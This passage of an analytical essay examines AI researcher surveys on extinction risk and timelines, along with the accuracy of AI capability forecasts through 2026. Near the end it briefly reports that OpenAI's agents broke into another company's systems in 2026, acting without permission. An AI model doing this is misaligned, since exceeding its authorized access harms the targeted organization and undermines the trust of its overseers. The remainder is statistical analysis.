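Researchers' views could have changed somewhat even though their answer stayed at 5 percent. Respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would exist, but were not given a date. A researcher who now expected it thirteen years sooner could therefore give the same number and still have more reason to worry about their own children. Hinton's change of message in 2023 was roughly of this kind. Five percent is also a convenient round number for someone with no firm opinion.

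Even so, the public message on danger changed far more than the survey answers did. That makes it more likely that researchers became more willing to say publicly what they would already have said in a survey, or that reporters began calling different researchers. A researcher who consistently put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could, without lying, have written in 2015 that AI would very probably turn out fine and in 2023 that the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

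Support for safety research grew before the public message changed. The share of respondents who wanted it to have higher priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, when many prominent researchers were warning the public against hype, and by only 2 points in 2023, the year of the open letters. Grace and her colleagues also summarized for respondents Stuart Russell's argument that with very advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated it as more important and harder than respondents in 2016 had. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, a view close to Ng's reason for leaving the subject to others.

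In 2023, 55 percent of respondents said that public concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with researchers' median estimate of 5 percent for outcomes like extinction, because someone who worries about a badly specified objective may still be annoyed by stories about robots that become conscious and hate people.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have kept moving closer. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, but this must be a mistake, since its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 respondents answered long before the break-ins and resignations of 2026.

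### Seventy years between two wordings

Researchers in 2023 gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too, or will be able to very soon. The gap has been more than sixty years in every wave of the survey. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, assigned at random, so nobody had to reconcile the two forecasts.

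Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities in a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only respondents asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also forget the instruction about feasibility and imagine hospitals actually replacing their surgeons.

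The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own. Thinking about everything a surgeon does, even for a few minutes, may have made them push their forecasts back. Whatever the reason for the gap, people can truthfully cite 2116 to calm the public or 2047 to alarm it.

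A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and her colleagues asked half of the respondents in what year the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent, and their answers put it 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and those answers implied that the chance would reach 50 percent in 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the field's forecast moved after ChatGPT.

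This is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a date, but a much weaker reason to distrust the shift from 2060, because Grace and her colleagues combined the two wordings in the same way in each survey. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Questions about danger have the same problem. Besides dividing probability among the five outcomes, each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked about AI advances in general, 47 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, compared with 51 percent of those asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The difference could be due to chance, but people tend to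 find a disaster more believable when the question gives a cause.

The most extreme example comes from outside the field. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, describes an experiment that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. When people answered with "1 in X" odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

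The experiment's respondents were college graduates with no special knowledge of AI, and Grace and colleagues think that training in mathematics may protect AI researchers from so large a swing. They also found that surveyed researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, though one might expect people with more practice at thinking about rare events to give lower ones. This offers some reassurance that the estimates don't simply reflect inexperience with rare events, but people who already found the risk plausible are also more likely to have spent time thinking about it. The 5 percent figure is not precise to within a percentage point.

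### The same answers, different headlines

Even when a survey question's wording is fixed, accurate summaries of the same answers can leave readers with very different impressions. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, while the mean is about 15 percent. A newspaper could accurately report that a typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, that researchers put it at 15 percent on average, that two in five see at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome, or that three in five put the risk at 5 percent or less.

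The mean depends heavily on the most worried researcher. If that researcher's answer changes from 60 percent to 90, the mean rises to 21 percent, and if it changes to 20, the mean falls to 7. The median stays at 5 percent in both cases. Similarly, the mean in the real survey fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, while the median didn't move. The median better describes a typical researcher, but someone who thinks the most worried researchers may know something the others don't has reason to look at the mean, or better still at the whole spread of answers.

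Researchers' answers varied widely, and most were unsure. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

### Who answered, who refused and who paid

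Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues reached in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Scott Alexander had raised this possibility in 2015.

AI Impacts denies that the response rate was low. The median response rate in a review of 199 online surveys was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10 percent. This is a fair defense of the effort put into the survey, but a normal response rate can still produce an unrepresentative sample, so it doesn't answer the objection.

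Grace's other replies are better. The invitation was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 10 percent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Most usefully, she showed that activists can't have produced the median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, because the median was the same among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little.

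Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond. They expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than other respondents and gave a higher median chance of extinction, so their lower response rate probably made researchers as a whole look less concerned than they were.

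One critic suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers instead and paying them twice as much. That seems right, because a thousand answers from a quarter of the people invited would be more useful than several thousand from a small fraction of those invited.

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had co-written the field's semi-official reassurance of 2015, read the questions and declined to take part because he objected to them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, asking researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction promotes the idea that it might. The survey's structure partly supports him. Respondents who think high-level machine intelligence will never exist still have to suppose that it will, and then divide 100 percent among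 five outcomes, the last of which includes extinction. Some may give that outcome a small percentage merely out of caution.

Grace replies that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. She also doubts that many people skipped the survey for Dietterich's reasons. A tiny informal poll suggested that those reasons might account for about 10 percent of nonrespondents. Grace thinks that figure is too high and argues that even 10 percent would make little difference.

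A short calculation shows that she is right, though not by a wide margin. Suppose that 10 percent of nonrespondents refused on principle and would all have answered zero, and that the other nonrespondents resemble those who took part. The refusers are then 8.5 percent of all invited researchers. On the question about the five outcomes, 42 percent of actual respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5 percent. Including the refusers raises that share to about 47 percent of all invited researchers, which leaves the median unchanged. The median would drop below 5 percent only if about one in six nonrespondents were refusers of this kind, and nobody has established whether there were that many.

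The remaining complaint is about the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and both also fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts has ties to the same community. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

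Her reply is a good response to the suspicion that somebody skewed the answers, and anyone who doubts them can check the questions and anonymized data, which are public. But Dietterich objected to the questions, and a sponsor's interests can affect a survey earlier, through the choice of what to ask. The best way to test whether the questions create the worry is to look at what researchers say when other people ask them different questions.

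### What researchers said to other questions

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about a fifth of those they contacted, mainly about how to govern AI. Respondents trusted scientific associations and international bodies such as the United Nations to manage AI in the public interest. They trusted most Western technology companies less, and had little trust in Facebook or national militaries. A strong majority wanted the field to give safety research higher priority and to review papers for possible harms before publishing them. A few months earlier, many of their colleagues had ridiculed OpenAI for holding back GPT-2.

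Zhang and colleagues also asked about the five long-run outcomes of HLMI. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, so opinion may have been less stable than the constant 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey suggests.

Researchers gave calmer answers when asked how optimistic they were or whether a catastrophe was plausible. In 2023 the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72 percent were somewhat or extremely optimistic. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war.

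In April 2025, a Pew Research Center report compared the views of about 1,000 American AI experts with those of more than 5,000 other adults. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. But more than half of people in both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and far fewer worried that it would regulate AI too much. Most of the experts therefore did not share the main worry of Ng and Yann LeCun, who warned in 2024 about excessive regulation in California.

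An AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in March 2025. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy percent opposed halting AGI research until it could be fully controlled. But 77 percent thought designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit was more important than pursuing AGI directly. The respondents answered well before the progress that frightened insiders in 2026.

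A much smaller survey that year, of 111 AI experts, was about why they disagree. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that Russell's coffee robot illustrates. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

The people who ran the survey concluded that anyone explaining AI safety to researchers should begin with its basic concepts. That may be right, but the finding doesn't show that unconcerned researchers would start to worry if they read more, because researchers who already consider the subject foolish have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The finding does suggest that many researchers had never come across Bostrom's argument in the years of public reassurance, and so were not rejecting it.

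### "What worries you most about AI?"

The most direct challenge to the AI Impacts survey is a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. It let them answer "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk. They were much more concerned about misinformation, misuse and other nearer harms, and their priorities among risks were surprisingly close to the public's. The team reported these results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

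The open question avoids Dietterich's objection because it doesn't suggest extinction to the respondents. But the answer in the title doesn't follow from their responses. Respondents could name only one worry, so somebody who thought misinformation nearly certain and extinction 5 percent likely might name misinformation and still be very concerned about extinction. Etzioni had made a similar mistake with his own survey in 2016. UCL's result does show that few researchers consider existential risk the most pressing problem, which nobody could have guessed from the joint letters.

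The AI Impacts survey produced a similar result. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups with powerful tools, authoritarian control and inequality came next, each above 70 percent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked lower.

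AI Impacts, while defending its own survey, put UCL's response rate at about 4 percent. Doubts about who answered therefore apply more strongly to UCL's calmer result than to AI Impacts' more alarming one. The UCL team's other conclusion, which does not depend on an exact percentage, was that researchers hold a wide range of views, but that these are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of whom lead AI companies (Tech Brew, 2025).

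### Should development slow down?

In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the usual worry about losing a race. Thirty-five percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. Only 5 percent wanted "much slower" progress. Neither the thousands who signed that spring's request for a six-month pause nor the opponents who confidently said that slowing down would be a terrible idea therefore represented the field.

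Opinion may since have shifted a great deal. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A rise from 35 percent to more than half would fit the events of that summer, but how much of it reflects changed opinions depends on whom the surveyors asked. They also asked about the most advanced systems, not AI progress in general. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want companies to be a little more careful with people who want them to close, so the majority would include both Dario Amodei and someone who wants a permanent ban.

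Interviews help explain why some researchers had begun to favor slowing down. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at frontier AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. Twenty named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers mostly agreed that AI would progress from assisting with research to doing it by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

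A group of 25 selected people can't show how common a view is in the field, but the larger 2023 survey had already found the same split. The median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only 10 percent.

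### How one researcher could give all these answers

One researcher could consistently give nearly all of these answers. A machine learning professor might expect HLMI around 2047 through a method nobody has invented yet, think it will probably do a lot of good, and give a 5 percent chance that it ends in something like extinction. She would tell Pew she is more excited than concerned, and tell the AAAI panel that scaling up current methods won't be enough. She would tell UCL that misinformation worries her most, because she sees it every day. She would agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, want more money for safety research, and oppose a halt to AGI research in 2025. A reporter could present her as an optimist, a skeptic or someone who thinks her own field has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity.

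She can't account for the difference between 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022 for the same list of outcomes, which must come from different respondents, a change of opinion or the details of how each team asked. If she favored slowing down in November 2026, she had probably changed her mind since she opposed a halt, though the two positions aren't strictly contradictory.

The surveys drew mostly on people who publish papers or attend conferences. This samples a scientific field reasonably well, but it is a poor way to reach everyone who builds the most advanced AI, because their companies publish only some of their work. The warnings of 2026 came largely from inside those companies, and in the 2025 interviews people who worked there expected faster change than academics did. Testing Coxon's claim about what his senior colleagues said in private would require an anonymous survey of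 the companies' own staff, not of published authors.

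## Capability surprises as a cause

Researchers who changed their public message usually explained that AI had progressed faster than they expected. Bengio and Hinton both said so in 2023, and Dario Amodei wrote something similar in 2026. They were probably sincere, but people misremember how surprised they were, and someone who has just reversed a well-known opinion has some reason to remember the evidence as startling. Dated forecasts avoid this problem because they record what people expected beforehand. If a machine did something much sooner than informed people had forecast, that was a capability surprise.

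If capability surprises changed what researchers told the public, large surprises should have come shortly before the change. Equally large surprises at other times should also have changed what researchers said.

### Go and the milestones of 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The methods that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 did not work well for Go, because a Go player has roughly 250 legal moves each turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. The networks learned from records of human games, then from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo's win came about two years after Rémi Coulom, who had written one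 of the best earlier Go programs, guessed in 2014 that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap.

Researchers' public message hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. That September, a Stanford panel found that AI posed no imminent threat to humanity, and Oren Etzioni wrote that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Researchers had a decent reason to stay calm, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Still, such a large and famous surprise led to almost no public alarm from researchers, so surprise alone can't be enough to change what they tell the public.

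Soon after the match, AI Impacts asked researchers in its first survey when machines would manage 32 specific tasks. For each task, the survey produced a year by which researchers thought machines had a 50% chance of succeeding. Some of those years have passed, and machines have already done some of the tasks forecast for later years.

| Task | Even odds by about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
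| Beat the best players at StarCraft, a strategy video game | 2022 | A program outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019, but still lost to some of the best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Language models could by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems; the best student had scored 90 |

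The respondents' forecasts were quite accurate for games, too optimistic for laundry and a few years too late for essays. Their forecast for the mathematics contest was off by a quarter of a century. Judging the field's foresight by only one of these forecasts can make it look either excellent or hopeless.

### The repeated surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made much the same mistake about mathematics for years. The MATH benchmark, which researchers use to compare models, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. In August 2021 the best score was about 7 percent. Jacob Steinhardt, the co-author of *Troubling Trends*, commissioned forecasts from people who competed for prize money. They predicted about 13 percent for the end of June 2022 and about 52 percent for 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced a model that scored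 50 percent, close to the forecast for 2025.

The same forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on another question, about image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering, so they weren't just cautious about AI in general.

That summer the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament on threats to humanity. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2025, the institute reviewed the questions whose outcomes were known by then. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent. Three of these questions were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (which tests understanding of long passages). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters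 Think About the Future of AI Research* confirms that both groups underestimated progress on all three.

The remaining question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the best secondary-school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, marked out of 42 in total, so a guessed final answer earns few marks. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. They gave it only a 2.3 percent and an 8.6 percent chance, respectively, of happening by 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's model scored 35, enough for gold, as recorded in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) on the website AI Forecast Ledger.

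Events with a probability of 2.3 percent do sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. They are better counted as one big mistake than as four. But forecasters then made the same mistake again. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) were less pessimistic, giving a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes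 problem about the flow of fluids. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had himself given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### Forecasts that overshot

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55 percent more of them than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even a correct forecast about images would not have been enough to justify his advice, because radiologists also talk to patients and advise other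 doctors.

People who built driverless cars were also too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's license when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for taxi services in 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and Ford never delivered its car. Like the forecast about laundry, these predictions were about machines that operate in the physical world, where solving the last few rare situations can take longer than all the earlier work.

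AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's remark on radiologists, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd, who scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress, concluded that the companies' leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His finding weakens the case that the leaders were selling hype, which the four failures seem to support.

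The two assessments are compatible. A prediction for December that comes true the next summer is wrong if forecasts are scored only as hits or misses, but it may be much closer than one that put the same event in 2040. The most prominent predictions also tend to be the boldest, so a list of them will probably contain a higher share of overestimates than forecasts in general.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own measurable predictions for 2025 with the outcome and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they described. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent with later data. Their predictions were still more accurate than those of people who expected hardly any change.

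### How well people predicted 2025

The surprises might have stopped once everyone knew that language models improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined a survey in which 421 people had tried to predict how AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% soon after) | 40% | 40.7% |
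| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in software | 55% (71.7% soon after) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

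The median forecaster was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a little high on software and too low on hacking. Among the forecasts about companies, the largest error was on revenue, which reached almost twice the forecast. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that a correct one would have raised typical forecasts only to about $19 billion. Forecasters also expected far more public concern than there was. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

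Half of this unusual group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. Their good record on benchmarks shows that someone who believed the recent trend would continue could predict 2025 fairly well, but most people, including most experts, did not believe it firmly enough.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better guide to broader expert opinion. Every month the Forecasting Research Institute asks several hundred people from industry, universities and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for forecasts about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. The error was less serious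 than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, of which the new model solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

Another measure, from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

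### The revised timelines of 2026

Such results changed the panel's forecasts only a little. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of their valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of their labor.

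The question behind the headline date had two parts. Respondents first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median was 80 percent. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. An expert who gave the median answer to both parts sees only a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and a 60 percent chance by 2065, so the expert's even-odds date falls between those years.

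The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among those who answered in mid-2025 and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had, so their larger revision is consistent with the idea that surprise changes minds about capability.

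The largest revisions came from a small group, the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

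Less than three months later they thought they had been badly wrong. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the scores of the company's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, enough on its own to make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the old rate.

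Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance to so large a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

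The members of the AI Futures Project are forecasters, not a sample of AI researchers. Even large surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, and people who work on timelines for a living are a much more selected group. The panel's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 also refer to different achievements, and the panel answered before the summer's events. For these reasons, the 23-year gap between the two dates does not measure a change in expert opinion.

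### The timing of 2023 and 2026

The timing of the 2023 warnings fits well with surprise as a cause. Scores on the MATH benchmark jumped in mid-2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, and Bengio and Hinton issued their warnings within weeks of GPT-4. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after hardly changing since 2016. Language models were probably harder to dismiss than a Go program because they could do many kinds of work, including the researchers' own, and anyone could try them.

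In 2026 insiders raised the alarm before most outside forecasters had changed their dates. The employees made their joint request in July, and Paul Christiano's warning, reported by Chivers, came in September. In between, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts had hardly changed. METR's later findings suggest a reason. People inside Anthropic could see that progress there had been speeding up for months, while METR removed some of the key evidence even from its November report. This supports surprise as a cause, but not decisively. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that same summer, so employees may have been reacting as much to what the models did without permission as to what they could do.

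### Same results, opposite conclusions

Surprise explains much less about why LeCun and Hinton, who saw the same models at the same time, gave the public opposite messages. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 forecasts may help explain the difference. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate, so the year's scores didn't show which group was right about HLMI. People can also disagree about what such scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts more trust in benchmarks as a guide to general ability than Ege Erdil does. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

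Two sensible researchers can start with the same estimate, see the same result, and end up far apart. Suppose both give a 20 percent chance that larger language models will lead to human-level AI, and a model then passes a difficult law exam. The first researcher thinks a pass had an 80 percent chance of happening if larger models will lead to human-level AI, and a 20 percent chance if they won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two figures, which is 4. Odds of 1 to 4 become even odds, so the first researcher now gives a 50 percent chance.

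The second researcher believes that language models lack something essential, perhaps the ability to plan, and that law exams don't test for it. This researcher thinks a model had an 80 percent chance of passing if language models are on the right path, and a 60 percent chance if they aren't. The ratio of those chances is only 1.33, so the pass raises the researcher's probability that language models are on the right path from 20 percent to 25. After another result of the same kind, the first researcher is at 80 percent and the second at 31, although both started at 20 percent, saw the same evidence and made no mistake in arithmetic.

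It is more reasonable to say that a model passed an exam without planning if you said beforehand that this was possible, because later tests can check that claim. If you decide it only after each success, no result can count against your view. In January 2022 LeCun gave an example of something he thought text alone could not teach: if you push a table with a phone on it, the phone moves too. He argued that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year ChatGPT could answer such questions. LeCun still believed that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, and he could reasonably say that one right answer about a phone doesn't prove otherwise. But he had chosen the example himself, so he should have become somewhat less confident in his view when it failed.

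More recently, Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus was still telling people that year not to worry about extinction by 2030. He could consistently hold that view despite being wrong about mathematics, because computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually easy for AI to practice on, and most work isn't like that. People who are worried about AI can also keep their view when evidence goes against it. *AI 2027* could move its dates back and keep the rest of its story when 2025 went more slowly than it had described.

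### Why dates moved more than danger

A new benchmark score is direct evidence about what AI can do, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will pursue the wrong goals or whether people will notice in time. It would therefore probably change researchers' timelines more than their estimates of risk. In the surveys of published researchers, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became much earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

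Faster progress should still raise the risk somewhat. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if progress was slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed adds danger because it leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before such a catastrophe.

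In a simplified case where progress is either slow or rapid, an expert who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance should put the risk at 3.6 percent (a fifth of the 10 percent risk under rapid progress plus four-fifths of the 2 percent risk under slow progress). If new models then raise the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, the risk becomes 6 percent. That increase is serious but much less dramatic than the change from Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars to a joint statement about extinction.

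Hinton had been pessimistic since 2015 about controlling advanced AI, so expecting it sooner was enough to change his public message. An earlier date gave LeCun much less reason to change his, because he expected engineers to keep such machines under control.

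## Employers, money and legal limits on speech as a cause

Hinton had just left Google when he warned of extinction in 2023, and LeCun was working for Meta when he called such warnings ridiculous. People who explain researchers' public message by money disagree about which message is more profitable, so who paid the two men doesn't easily explain why they said different things after watching the same progress.

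### Does calm pay, or alarm?

The older suspicion is that AI companies want their scientists to tell reporters there is nothing to fear, because frightened voters ask for regulation, which costs companies money.

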